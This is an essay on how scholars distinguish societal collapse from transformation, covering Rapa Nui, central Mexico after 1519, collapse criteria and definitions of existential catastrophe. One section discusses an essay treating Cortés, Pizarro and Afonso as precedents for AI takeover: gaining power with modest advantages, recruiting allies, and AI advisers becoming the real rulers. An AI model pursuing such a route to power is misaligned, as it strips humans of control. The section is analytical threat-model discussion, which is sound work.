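In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) tested for the supposed crash without needing a headcount. They sequenced DNA from the remains of 15 islanders that collectors had taken to Paris in 1877 and 1935. These people lived after it but were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s, so their DNA should show any effects of the crash without those of the later disasters. When a population shrinks to a few survivors, their descendants inherit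 stretches of DNA from the same small group of ancestors. Geneticists can use the resulting patterns to estimate when a population was small and when it grew.

The estimates were lowest about 28 generations before the 15 were born, roughly when settlers first arrived, and rose steadily afterwards. Because different histories can sometimes produce similar curves, the team simulated many possible pasts, each starting with a small founding population, and varied the date and severity of a second crash. They then compared the results with the real genomes. The best match had no second crash, and histories in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the islanders survived fitted badly.

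The genetic evidence rules out the catastrophe in Diamond's account, but not smaller losses. The method tracks "effective" population size, which reflects how many people passed on their genes and is hard to convert into a headcount. The main statistical test distinguished crashes that cut the population by at least half from milder ones, so a famine that killed a fifth of the islanders might not show up.

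A second study from 2024 is weaker than its publicity suggests. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where stones kept the soil moist and added minerals. An earlier satellite survey had estimated that these gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (*Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, 2024) used infrared images, which distinguish gardens from roads and lava more reliably. They found only 0.76 square kilometres of gardens and calculated that these could have fed at most 3,901 people. Including fish and other crops, they estimated that the whole island could typically support about 3,000. Davis told State of the Planet, the Columbia Climate School's news site, that "the lesson is the opposite of the collapse theory".

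The calculation contains a tenfold error. The population table uses 760 hectares of gardens, but 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares. With the right figure, the same method gives at most about 390 people from the gardens, and about 300 for the typical capacity including other food. Visitors saw many times that number, so either the survey missed most of the gardens or the islanders got most of their food in other ways. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* reports that critics had already raised both possibilities, complaining that the map left out known gardens on the slopes of a large volcano and that the estimate ignored other kinds of farming. The new map does undermine estimates of 16,000 or more that relied on the old one, but it can't show how many people lived on the island.

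Radiocarbon dates are a third line of evidence, weaker than the genomes, but they have been used to mount a serious challenge to the critics of ecocide. Researchers add up the dates from an island's sites and treat the total for each period as a rough measure of how many people were active. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) used such a curve to argue that the population fell more than once before Europeans came, each time over several generations, as the climate changed and palm cover shrank. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) replied that the dips are no bigger than chance and radiocarbon calibration would produce. None of its fitted models includes a collapse, but it concedes that the dates are too few to show whether climate and deforestation affected the population.

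Much changed on the island before 1722. Stein, Curtin and colleagues studied leaf waxes in mud from two wetlands for *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025). They found that from about 1550 the island received 600 to 800 millimetres less rain a year than before. It now averages about 1,100. Over the following century islanders built fewer stone platforms for their statues. Power had belonged to people who could trace their descent from the first settlers, but men could now win it in a ritual athletic contest. The island's spiritual centre moved from the statue quarry to a crater with a reliable lake. By the definitions used so far, this was a transformation, and perhaps the collapse of a religious and political order. But Stein and colleagues found "no concrete basis" in the archaeology for a collapse of the population.

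Even the loss of the forest may not have been mainly the islanders' doing. TerraDaily reports that the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who both also worked on the garden survey, now attribute more of it to rats that arrived with the settlers.

The island's documented disaster came in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the population. After an international outcry a few of the captives returned, and smallpox then spread across the island. The population fell to an estimated 110, a loss of 96 per cent if about 3,000 people had lived there beforehand. That loss was greater than the one in the ecocide story and is far better documented. Diamond's book mentions the raids, but readers remembered its account of deforestation instead.

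By 2026 the revised account had reached a general audience. Marshall, in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, told readers of *Scientific American* that new evidence contradicts the theory that the Rapanui caused their own downfall. Eyre (2026), in *Rapa Nui’s Ruin Wasn’t ‘Ecocide.’ Stop Blaming The Victims*, accuses colonisers of wiping out the population and then persuading the world that the islanders had done it themselves. "Wiping out" is too strong, since the closest living relatives of the 15 people whose remains are in the Paris collection are today's Rapanui, who want the remains back. But Eyre is right that blame was at stake, because treating a society's destruction as a lesson about self-inflicted ruin hides the responsibility of any outsiders who caused it.

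### Central Mexico after 1519

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he and a much larger army of local allies took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Smallpox had arrived in 1520 and killed people on both sides of the war. Two more great epidemics followed, in 1545–1548 and 1576–1580.

Historians agree that the loss of life was enormous but disagree about the starting population. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, who led this research from the 1940s to the 1970s, estimated that central Mexico had 25.2 million people in 1519. They worked backwards from lists of the tribute that towns had paid the Aztecs, which meant guessing how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and how many paid nothing. Their figures for later years, which rely more on Spanish records, fall to 16.8 million in 1532, 6.3 million in 1548 and about 1.1 million in 1605.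 Rudolph Zambardino argued in 1980 that small errors in each guess multiply into a huge one, and preferred a starting figure of 5 to 10 million. Ángel Rosenblat estimated about 4.5 million for the whole of Mexico, with a decline of only about a quarter by 1570.

The estimate of the starting population affects the death toll much more than the proportion lost. If 1.1 million people were left in 1605, a starting population of 25 million means a loss of 96 per cent, 10 million means 89 per cent, and 5 million still means 78 per cent. To conclude that there was no catastrophe, one would also have to reject the low figures for around 1600. Thomas Whitmore's computer simulation of the valley around the capital, published in 1992, produced a loss of about 90 per cent. Losses of 78 to 96 per cent over 86 years average about 2 to 4 per cent a year, though most of the deaths came in the epidemics.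 Cook and Borah estimated that the population fell by more than 10 million between 1532 and 1548, a period that began a decade after the fighting for the capital had ended.

In *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992), James Lockhart found that many institutions survived these losses. Earlier historians had relied mainly on what Spaniards wrote, but Lockhart used documents in Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs and their neighbours. Local notaries had learned to write it in the Roman alphabet, and from the 1540s until late in the eighteenth century they recorded wills, land sales, council business and town histories.

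The basic political unit in these documents is the *altepetl*, a small state with its own territory, ruling family and sense of its own past. The Aztec empire had been a system for collecting tribute from many such states. They survived its fall, and the Spanish built on them. A Spaniard granted tribute and labour usually received those of one altepetl, collected through its existing ruler. Friars drew parish boundaries along the same lines. When the Spanish introduced town councils, the ruler often became the first governor and the nobles filled the other seats. Lockhart called the result "double mistaken identity", because each side took the new council for an institution it already knew.

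Nahuatl also changed slowly. For about a generation after 1519, its speakers mostly described new things in their own words, such as calling a horse a deer. Over the next century they borrowed Spanish nouns freely, but their grammar stayed largely the same. Spanish began to affect verbs and sentence structure only from about 1640, as more people spoke both languages. Lockhart took these stages as a measure of ordinary people's contact with Spaniards, which was very limited for a long time.

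This evidence is incomplete because notaries wrote for people with land to leave or an office to fill, so the documents contain little about the landless. The old priesthood and its public rituals did not survive, and temples were torn down across the region. The deaths eventually weakened the local institutions too. Around 1600, Spanish officials moved the survivors of depleted villages into fewer settlements, and some communities disappeared as separate units. But much of the local order lasted for generations.

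Sometimes the same document is evidence of both institutional continuity and the deaths. In Culhuacan, just south of Mexico City, notaries recorded dozens of wills around 1580, during an epidemic. They followed a set form, in front of witnesses, and assigned named plots of land to named heirs. Historians can use these wills to show that local government still worked. The people who dictated them were dying, often after their children had. If institutions were the only criterion for continuity, sixteenth-century Mexico would count as a successful transformation. But someone who looked only at population could miss that the altepetl, the local Nahua state, had survived.

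### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses the conquest of Mexico to discuss a different danger, that an AI system might seize power with only a modest technological advantage. Many people assume it would need overwhelming technology, since it would start out with few resources in a hostile world. As counterexamples, Kokotajlo cites Cortés, who took the Aztec empire; Francisco Pizarro, who began the conquest of the Incas with 168 soldiers; and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. All three had better weapons than their opponents, but not vastly better, and all three knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled with their own side. Kokotajlo credits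 their success to modest technical advantages combined with experience, planning and skilful diplomacy. He warns that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Readers first objected that disease explained the conquests. One pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas, and attributed the difference to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Plague had played no part in Afonso's victories. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a thread where he recorded his expectations before reading and scored them afterwards, he noted that Cortés had controlled the Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived,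 and that the disease also killed Cortés's allies.

These are fair points about how the Spanish won in 1521, but they are less helpful in explaining how the Spanish kept power. Kokotajlo had given a 60 per cent chance that he would find evidence that disease later helped them do so. He reported that he probably hadn't, but admitted that he might have forgotten to look by the time he reached that part of the book. The population figures suggest that he should have looked. If most of the deaths came after the conquest, disease may better explain why nobody drove the Spanish out than how they got in.

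The second objection was about continuity. One commenter in the same thread wrote that the answer to how Europeans conquered these places is "They didn't". The commenter argued that Cortés and Pizarro had toppled new and unpopular empires with the help of local allies, that most people in the Americas came under European control only much later, and that calling the two men conquerors repeats their own propaganda. Another reader, commenting below a talk by Kokotajlo in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, made the similar point that the Spanish at first left most native power structures alone, worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and labour. That matches what Lockhart found in the Nahuatl records.

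Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but disputed what followed from them. He dates a conquest to the point when resistance stops being realistic, so the Spanish had conquered the people of Mexico once they had no real chance of expelling the Spanish, even if the worst consequences took another century. This is a good answer, because an altepetl that kept its council, language and land records could still have lost any say over who ruled above it. Lockhart's evidence is consistent with this. But the date is hard to identify. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, with heavy Spanish losses, and he returned a year later.

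Continuity is a more serious problem for the essay's claim that a very small force can take over a very large society. By Kokotajlo's own figure, native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs and later received privileges from the Spanish crown. For the Tlaxcalans, this was a war against an old enemy, fought with useful foreign help. Kokotajlo can reply that a small force grows by recruiting allies, and that an AI could do the same. But the precedent then depends on existing divisions and on people who expect to gain by helping the newcomer. That is a narrower lesson than the one in the essay's summary, although the essay does imagine humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

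The Mexican death toll is a poor guide to how many people an AI takeover would kill. Smallpox spread without anyone's orders and killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, and AI systems carry no equivalent infection. An AI takeover might still follow a similar order of events. In Mexico, control at the top changed hands within about two years, but town councils, land records and the everyday language stayed recognisable for generations, so someone who checked only whether local offices were still open would have missed the conquest.

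## By what tests do scholars tell collapse from transformation?

Scholars have proposed several tests to tell collapse from transformation, but the tests measure different things, including a society's complexity, the state of its central institutions and its ability to feed people. The same events can therefore be a collapse by one test and not by another. A Mexican town that kept its council and land records while most of its people died, for example, is hard to classify.

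### Loss of complexity

The most widely cited test comes from Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). In his definition, a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so he excludes Charlemagne's Carolingian empire, which he regards as a failed attempt to build an empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls slower or less severe losses weakness or decline.

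For Tainter, complexity has two dimensions, inequality and heterogeneity. Inequality is unequal rank and access to resources. Heterogeneity is the number of different parts and roles in a society, and how its people are spread among them. A band of hunter-gatherers has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list 10,000 to 20,000 occupations.

Tainter attributes collapse to diminishing returns. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers and specialists. Early additions bring large benefits for few resources, but later ones take more resources and achieve less. Eventually the society has no reserves left to survive a shock, or its members see little reason to keep supporting it. Breaking up into simpler units may then be a sensible choice. Tainter doubts that collapse is always a catastrophe, and cites an estimate that small, self-governing communities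 were the norm for 99.8 per cent of human history.

His own examples fit the speed requirement badly. His main cases were the western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chacoans of the American Southwest. The western empire took about a century to break up after Adrianople, and Maya cities stopped erecting dated monuments over roughly two centuries, so on a strict reading both declined rather than collapsed.

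Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) raise deeper objections in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*. Tainter later wrote that the Byzantine Empire revived itself in the seventh century by sharply cutting back its government and letting the economy reorganise around self-sufficient manors. That looks like a rapid loss of complexity, so his definition seems to class this successful rescue as a collapse. He could reply that the drop was too small to count, but the case still shows that societies sometimes simplify to survive. Tainter also counts inequality as complexity, so a country that shared its wealth more evenly while keeping all its professions would become less complex in his sense, though hardly anyone would call that a step towards collapse.

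### Checklists and thresholds

In 1979 the archaeologist Colin Renfrew published "Systems Collapse as Social Transformation", which includes a checklist of about twenty signs that an early state has collapsed. Ross (1993), in *Look upon my works, ye mighty, and despair*, reproduces it. The signs fall into four groups:

- The central administration fails. Palaces empty, the army breaks into small units and literacy disappears.
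- The traditional elite vanishes, along with its rich burials, grand houses and luxury goods.
- The centralised economy stops working. Nobody issues coins, trade shrinks, and farmers go back to growing a bit of everything.
- People abandon many settlements, often for smaller or more defensible ones, and the population falls.

Renfrew allowed about a hundred years for all this. The checklist makes archaeologists look at many kinds of evidence, but it has no minimum score. Someone who finds only twelve of the twenty signs still has to decide whether to call the case a collapse.

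Ross argues that the list doesn't fit its most famous example, the Roman Empire. He says the empire never collapsed, but that its centre of power moved to the richer east and the western provinces drifted out of its control. Like other arguments based on the eastern empire's survival, this doesn't settle whether the West collapsed. Ross thinks his argument barely weakens Renfrew's theory, because Renfrew was writing about early states and Rome arguably belongs to a different class.

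Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, wanted thresholds that researchers could measure. They study societies together with the ecosystems they depend on, and they require four things before they call a change a collapse:

- Lost identity: the key actors, parts and interactions that defined the system disappear.
- Speed: the loss takes less than a generation, which for human societies usually means under 25 years.
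- Lost capital: the system loses a substantial share of its people, wealth, infrastructure or habitat.
- Lasting effects: the consequences persist for longer than a generation.

The requirement of lasting effects excludes temporary breakdowns that Tainter's definition could include. Tainter quotes an eyewitness account of Istanbul in 1918, where three weeks without a working government left the city with failing electricity, unsafe water and police who lived by blackmail. The breakdown was rapid and severe, but Istanbul recovered.

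Identity is the hardest of the four to define. Cumming and Peterson accept that it depends on the observer's interests. A girl who turns eighteen becomes a different person in law but remains the same person to her friends. Cumming and Peterson therefore want researchers to state which features define a system and how much of each it can lose. Nobody has worked out a threshold of this kind for a kingdom, but a forested landscape might stop counting as one when trees cover less than 45 per cent of it, because around that point the surviving patches become more disconnected than connected.

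The 25-year limit excludes some changes that people commonly call collapses. Detroit's population fell from about 2 million in 1950 to about 700,000 in 2013, which is too slow to count. The decline of the western Roman Empire was also too slow.

Steel and colleagues object that a change can meet all four criteria without seeming to be a collapse. Suppose the world replaced fossil fuels by 2050. Oil companies, pipelines and tanker fleets would disappear within about 25 years, their owners would lose a great deal of capital, and the change would be very hard to undo. By these criteria, the old energy system would have collapsed, even though everyone still had electricity. Cumming and Peterson could answer that the system's identity lies in supplying energy, which never stopped. But then whether the change counts as a collapse depends almost entirely on how the researcher defines the system.

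### Basic needs

Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo's popular article, which defines collapse by unmet needs, summarises two longer papers. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* extends the definition from whole societies to any system that provides a service, such as growing food, keeping order or running a market. The system collapses when it no longer has the materials or organisation to carry out its basic functions for most of the people in it, and the loss is hard to reverse. A three-day power cut after a storm doesn't count, because engineers can soon reverse it.

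The companion paper, *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), explains how this differs from the older tests. A loss of complexity, central control or identity indicates collapse only if it causes basic functions to fail. An empire that splits into working independent states has not undergone societal collapse, nor has a dictatorship that becomes a better-run democracy. The paper also drops the requirement that collapse be fast, since societies with a lot to protect may fend off a threat for decades or even centuries before they fail.

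Capacity is judged against the size of the earlier population. A farming system that used to feed a million people and can now feed only a hundred thousand has collapsed, even if it feeds those hundred thousand well. In the post-Roman West, the population settled at a level that less productive farms could support. The survivors may eventually have eaten well enough, but that wouldn't show that the earlier society had escaped collapse.

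Steel and colleagues test their definition on a small island state that the sea has made uninhabitable. They work through four outcomes:

- Other countries refuse the islanders, and most cannot meet their basic needs. The society has collapsed.
- Other countries take them in as refugees and provide for them, but the island's government dissolves. The government has collapsed and the society has not.
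- The government survives abroad, sells fishing licences for its old waters and works for its citizens. Nothing has collapsed.
- The government survives only as a flag, a website and a seat at the United Nations. The government has collapsed in practice, although the society may not have.

Definitions based on transformation would call all four cases a collapse, because the people leave their island for good in each one. Steel and colleagues can distinguish starving refugees from resettled ones, which is surely an important difference.

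Their verdict on the resettled refugees is less convincing. They accept that the islanders would have become a marginalised ethnic minority in another country. Many islanders might reasonably feel that their society had ended, even if their hosts fed them well. The basic-needs test is better at identifying what makes a collapse terrible for the people in it than at showing whether a particular society still exists.

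### Eric Cline's grades for the Bronze Age

The kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean broke down around 1200 BC. The archaeologist Eric Cline blamed a "perfect storm" of invasions, natural disasters and shifts in climate, whose effects spread through kingdoms linked by trade and alliances. His later book, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), asks how each society fared over the next few centuries. It borrows three grades from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. A society copes if it gets by with the means it already has, adapts if it adjusts to the new conditions, and transforms if it changes its basic character. Cline judged that the Phoenicians and Cypriots transformed and prospered, the Assyrians and Babylonians adapted, and the Egyptians only just coped. The Hittite state in central Anatolia disappeared.

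Cline's grades avoid giving one verdict to a whole region. Neighbours who faced much the same crisis ended up in very different conditions, which the phrase "Bronze Age collapse" hides. But "transformed" is Cline's top grade, so he uses it as praise, while other scholars use the word for any deep change. Karl Butzer and Georgina Endfield even define societal collapse as a large-scale transformation with long-term effects, including on settlement, politics and ideology. *Introducing Collapse*, the first chapter of Guy Middleton's *Understanding Collapse* (2017), asks whether Britain would count as having collapsed, in that sense, when it gave women the vote.

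### Six criteria for continuity

Scholars usually look for continuity in descent, language, institutions, material life, self-description or values. Historically, each of these has sometimes lasted while something else failed.

Descent, the survival of a people's biological line, is a very easy test to pass, since even a nearly destroyed population can leave descendants. On Rapa Nui, descent continued through the slave raids and smallpox of the 1860s, which destroyed much of the islanders' society. Descent is also the one test that an AI successor could never pass, however much else it carried on.

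Languages and scripts can long outlast the states that used them. People in Mesopotamia, now mostly Iraq, may have kept writing in cuneiform until the third century AD, long after Persian and then Macedonian kings had taken over the region. *Introducing Collapse* considers it arbitrary to date the end of Mesopotamian civilisation to the last cuneiform tablet, or to any other single marker, because the parts of a civilisation change at different rates.

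Institutions survived in central Mexico while most of the population died. But an institution can keep its name after it has stopped doing anything. Tainter describes the Ik of northern Uganda, who still had clan names and villages, although the clans no longer organised anything and the villages had no political role. He relied on the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, whose bleak portrait of the Ik later researchers disputed. Even so, a researcher has to find out what an institution does as well as whether it exists, and this also applies to the island government that survives only as a website.

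The smiths of Aldborough kept up some of their material life, meaning how people house, feed and equip themselves, after Roman government in Britain had ended. Such continuity is easy to miss. Ross explains that archaeologists surveying the countryside around Rome dated late Roman sites by fine tableware from North Africa. Supplies were seriously disrupted from the 530s, when Constantinople reconquered the region and apparently diverted its exports. A farm could carry on as before and still be missed by the survey because it had no new African dishes. At San Donato, surveyors recorded a Renaissance church, and only a later study of land documents and excavation revealed a well-furnished site of the sixth to eighth centuries. One such site doesn't overturn the wider case for a poorer West, but it is a good reason to distrust any count of sites based on a single kind of pottery.

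Self-description is what people call themselves. The Byzantines called themselves Romans until 1453, although most of them spoke Greek and their emperors had long since lost Rome itself. Outsiders can also adopt a name they have little claim to. Renfrew's checklist includes new rulers who invent family trees linking them to the vanished state. Self-description is therefore good evidence of what people wanted to belong to, but weak evidence that anything had continued.

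Values can change while almost everything else stays in place. In the fourth century the Roman state adopted Christianity, and it later banned the worship of gods it had honoured for centuries. The emperors, the tax collectors and the Latin language remained. Zosimus, a pagan historian writing in Constantinople around 500, thought Christianity had morally ruined the empire and led to the loss of the West, while Christians saw the same change as the empire's salvation.

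Values can also be revived after a long gap. *Introducing Collapse* mentions the American attachment to liberty and the US Senate as signs that Roman civilisation never collapsed. This stretches the idea of continuity, because the founders of the United States took their senate from books about Rome, and no unbroken succession of senators connects the two.

### The ship of Theseus

Scholars who have chosen a criterion must still decide how much can change before continuity is lost. The Greek writer Plutarch describes how the Athenians preserved the ship of their legendary king Theseus by replacing each plank as it rotted. Philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. Replacing one plank doesn't seem to create a new ship. But identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If every replacement preserves the ship's identity, a vessel with none of the original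 planks is still the original ship. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that someone had saved the old planks and reassembled them. The repaired ship and the reassembled one can't both be the ship of Theseus, because they are two different ships.

A society replaces nearly all its members every hundred years or so, and nobody thinks it ends as a result. Gradual change in customs and institutions is harder to judge. Suppose each generation keeps 90 per cent of the customs it inherits, with every custom equally likely to be lost. No generation would notice a break with the one before. But only about 48 per cent of the original customs would remain after seven generations, and about 12 per cent after twenty generations, or roughly five centuries.

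The philosopher Derek Parfit dealt with a similar problem about persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is that a future person has the right psychological links to you, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. He distinguished two ways in which these links can hold:

- Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last Tuesday. It comes in degrees and isn't transitive. A woman of eighty may remember being forty, and at forty she may have remembered being ten, but at eighty she may remember nothing about being ten.
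- Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Parfit counted a connection from one day to the next as strong if it includes at least half the direct links that people normally have.

The same distinction explains the society in which each generation keeps 90 per cent of the previous one's customs. Each generation is strongly connected to the next, so an unbroken chain runs from the first to the last, but the direct connection between those two is weak. On a view like Parfit's, once we know which customs lasted and how the others were lost, there is no further fact about whether it is "really" the same society.

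In some ways this view suits societies better than persons. Most people feel that there must be a definite answer to whether they will survive an operation, and Parfit had to argue against that feeling. Few people feel as strongly about a club, so he used one as an illustration. A club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Parfit thought that whether this is the old club or a new one just like it is an empty question.

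He also imagined surgeons dividing one person's brain between two bodies. Each of the resulting people would have what matters in survival, although they couldn't both be identical to the original. The Roman Empire similarly had several heirs, including Constantinople, which kept the emperors, and the western kingdoms, which kept Latin. Historians can describe what each inherited without picking one as the true Rome.

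But the comparison fails over whose survival is at stake. In Parfit's cases, the person who has the psychological links is also the one who gains or loses by them. An earlier and a later society are linked by laws, councils and languages, while the gains and losses fall on individual people. In Culhuacan in 1580, the will-makers' legal customs were surviving very well even as the will-makers themselves were dying.

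There is also less agreement about which links matter for a society. Most people accept that memory and character are important to a person's survival, but there is no similar agreement on whether a society's religion matters more than its language, or its self-government more than its standard of living.

Parfit also came to think that any cause of the psychological links would be enough. That is hard to accept when applied to societies. Parents may stop speaking a language to their children because they prefer another one, or because teachers beat children who speak it. The degree of continuity could be the same in both cases, but only one involves a serious wrong. Parfit's claim that survival comes in degrees applies to societies too, but the degree of continuity can't show how well people fared or whether anyone wronged them.

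### Comparing the cases

The table applies the six criteria to eight changes. The entries are rough judgements. "Part" means that some important elements lasted and others didn't, and "lost" means mostly lost.

| Case | Descent | Language | Institutions | Material life | Self-description | Values | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Roman Empire outside Britain, 350–550 | Kept | Kept | Part | Lost | Part | Part | Disputed |
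| Roman Britain, 400–500 | Part | Lost | Lost | Part | Unclear | Unclear | Collapse |
| Eastern Roman Empire, 600–750 | Kept | Kept | Part | Part | Kept | Kept | Transformation |
| Southern lowland Maya, 750–1000 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Unclear | Part | Disputed |
| Rapa Nui, 1550–1722 | Kept | Kept | Part | Part | Unclear | Part | Increasingly, transformation |
| Rapa Nui, 1860–1880 | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept | Part | Collapse |
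| Central Mexico, 1519–1605 | Kept | Kept | Part | Part | Kept | Part | Collapse of population |
| Britain and its empire, 1920–1970 | Kept | Kept | Part | Kept | Kept | Part | Transformation |

Descent hardly distinguishes the cases, because some descendants survived in every one. A language test counts Roman Britain as a collapse but misses the disaster on Rapa Nui in the 1860s. Material life is a better test, although it also declined sharply in the eastern Roman empire, which historians usually say survived. The evidence for self-description and values is too patchy to sort the cases.

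The fate of institutions matches the usual verdicts most closely. Institutions were mostly lost in both of the plain collapses and only partly lost in the transformations. This is unsurprising, since *Introducing Collapse* finds that archaeologists mainly use "collapse" for the fairly rapid end of a state. They seldom use it for a fall in population, except in cases such as the deaths of native peoples under European colonialism. Central Mexico is one of those exceptions, and institutions are a poor guide to the verdict there. The result also depends on the unit of analysis. If the Mexican row described the Aztec empire instead of the local states beneath it, its entry for institutions would be "lost".

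No single criterion sorts the cases as historians do, and historians don't agree on all the cases. A profile of several criteria can record that Gaul kept its language and lost its trade, without reducing both facts to one label. It also shows where scholars disagree. Peter Brown's admirers and Bryan Ward-Perkins could agree on most of the entries for the western empire and still disagree about which criteria matter most. Blank or uncertain entries show where more evidence would help.

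The main drawback of a profile is that it doesn't give an overall verdict, and adding up the entries to get one easily misleads. Suppose "kept" scores one point, "part" half a point and "lost" nothing. Central Mexico then scores 4.5 out of 6, well above the western Roman Empire at 3.5 and almost level with the eastern empire at 5, even though most of central Mexico's people had died. Weighting the criteria equally is a value judgement, as any other weighting would be, and here it is a bad one. The criteria also overlap, since people who keep their language often keep their name for themselves, so a total may count the same survival twice.

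Weighting the six criteria differently wouldn't fully solve the problem, because none of them measures how many people died. Descent comes closest, but a few survivors are enough to satisfy it. A profile of continuity therefore needs a separate entry for deaths and unmet needs, and the test proposed by Steel and colleagues is most useful there.

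## How do philosophers define an existential catastrophe?

The tests for collapse compare a society with its past, while philosophers who write about existential catastrophe compare humanity's prospects before and after an event. Most of the loss they care about is therefore in the future. Their definitions have developed over about twenty years, mostly as attempts to fix earlier ones.

### From extinction to lost potential

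The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction, but Greaves finds that this needs amending. Humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. The end of human life on Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people had settled comfortably on other planets. Human extinction would still count even if aliens lived elsewhere. Greaves also allows for successor species, and arrives at a definition based on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

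A definition that counts only extinction can identify the wrong event as the catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though humanity lost most of its future when the regime became inescapable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the phrase "extinction risk" when people mean extinction, because everyone understands it.

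Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already offered a wider definition. It sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. "Terminal" also covers permanent, severe harm to people who survive, such as a life sentence in prison. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The inescapable regime therefore counts from the start. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would not count because humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom calls the prospect extremely horrible.

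Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" rules out a future in which civilisation is rich and powerful but life is awful. To explain why the future matters so much, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. If a billion people were alive at any time during that period, each living for about a century, there would be 10^16 more lives.

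Bostrom's definition requires the damage to be permanent. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that it would therefore exclude a case in which a civilisation is crippled for millions of years and then recovers.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction without naming it, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. By "humanity" he also means any new moral agents that people give rise to, as Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains. His main improvement was to include the near-complete destruction of that potential, such as a collapse from which recovery is still remotely possible. He deliberately left the threshold vague, but a catastrophe counts as existential only if very little of the potential remains. Convergence Analysis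 calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

### Lost expected value

Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had directly addressed the problem of remote chances five years before Ord's book. In their second example, a totalitarian regime controls the world and humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent an inescapable regime. But if people do escape and recover, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees, and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

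Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to 5. If the rulers later make escape impossible, it falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as two existential catastrophes, since each event destroys most of the expected value that remained.

In a survey published in *The Monist* in 2024, Greaves considers whether the definition needs expected value at all. The alternative is to define an existential catastrophe as whatever in fact destroys most of the future's value. Nobody could then be certain that a new dictatorship was an existential catastrophe until either the dictatorship or humanity had ended. The definition could also, oddly, count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe. Helping the stranger slightly changes when people meet and which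 children they have, and a century later one of those children might become a permanent world dictator. Greaves thinks one could accept this implication, because it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers. She still prefers a definition based on expected value, which avoids the implication because nobody could have predicted the dictatorship.

Her condition can be written in one line. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

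E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

On this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove. Suppose the future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and α is 0.5. An event that leaves 45 removes 55, which is above the threshold of 50, so it counts. Greaves considers 50 per cent and 90 per cent both reasonable values for α. At 90 per cent the threshold is 90, so the same event does not count. It would presumably fail Ord's test too, since 45 is not "very little".

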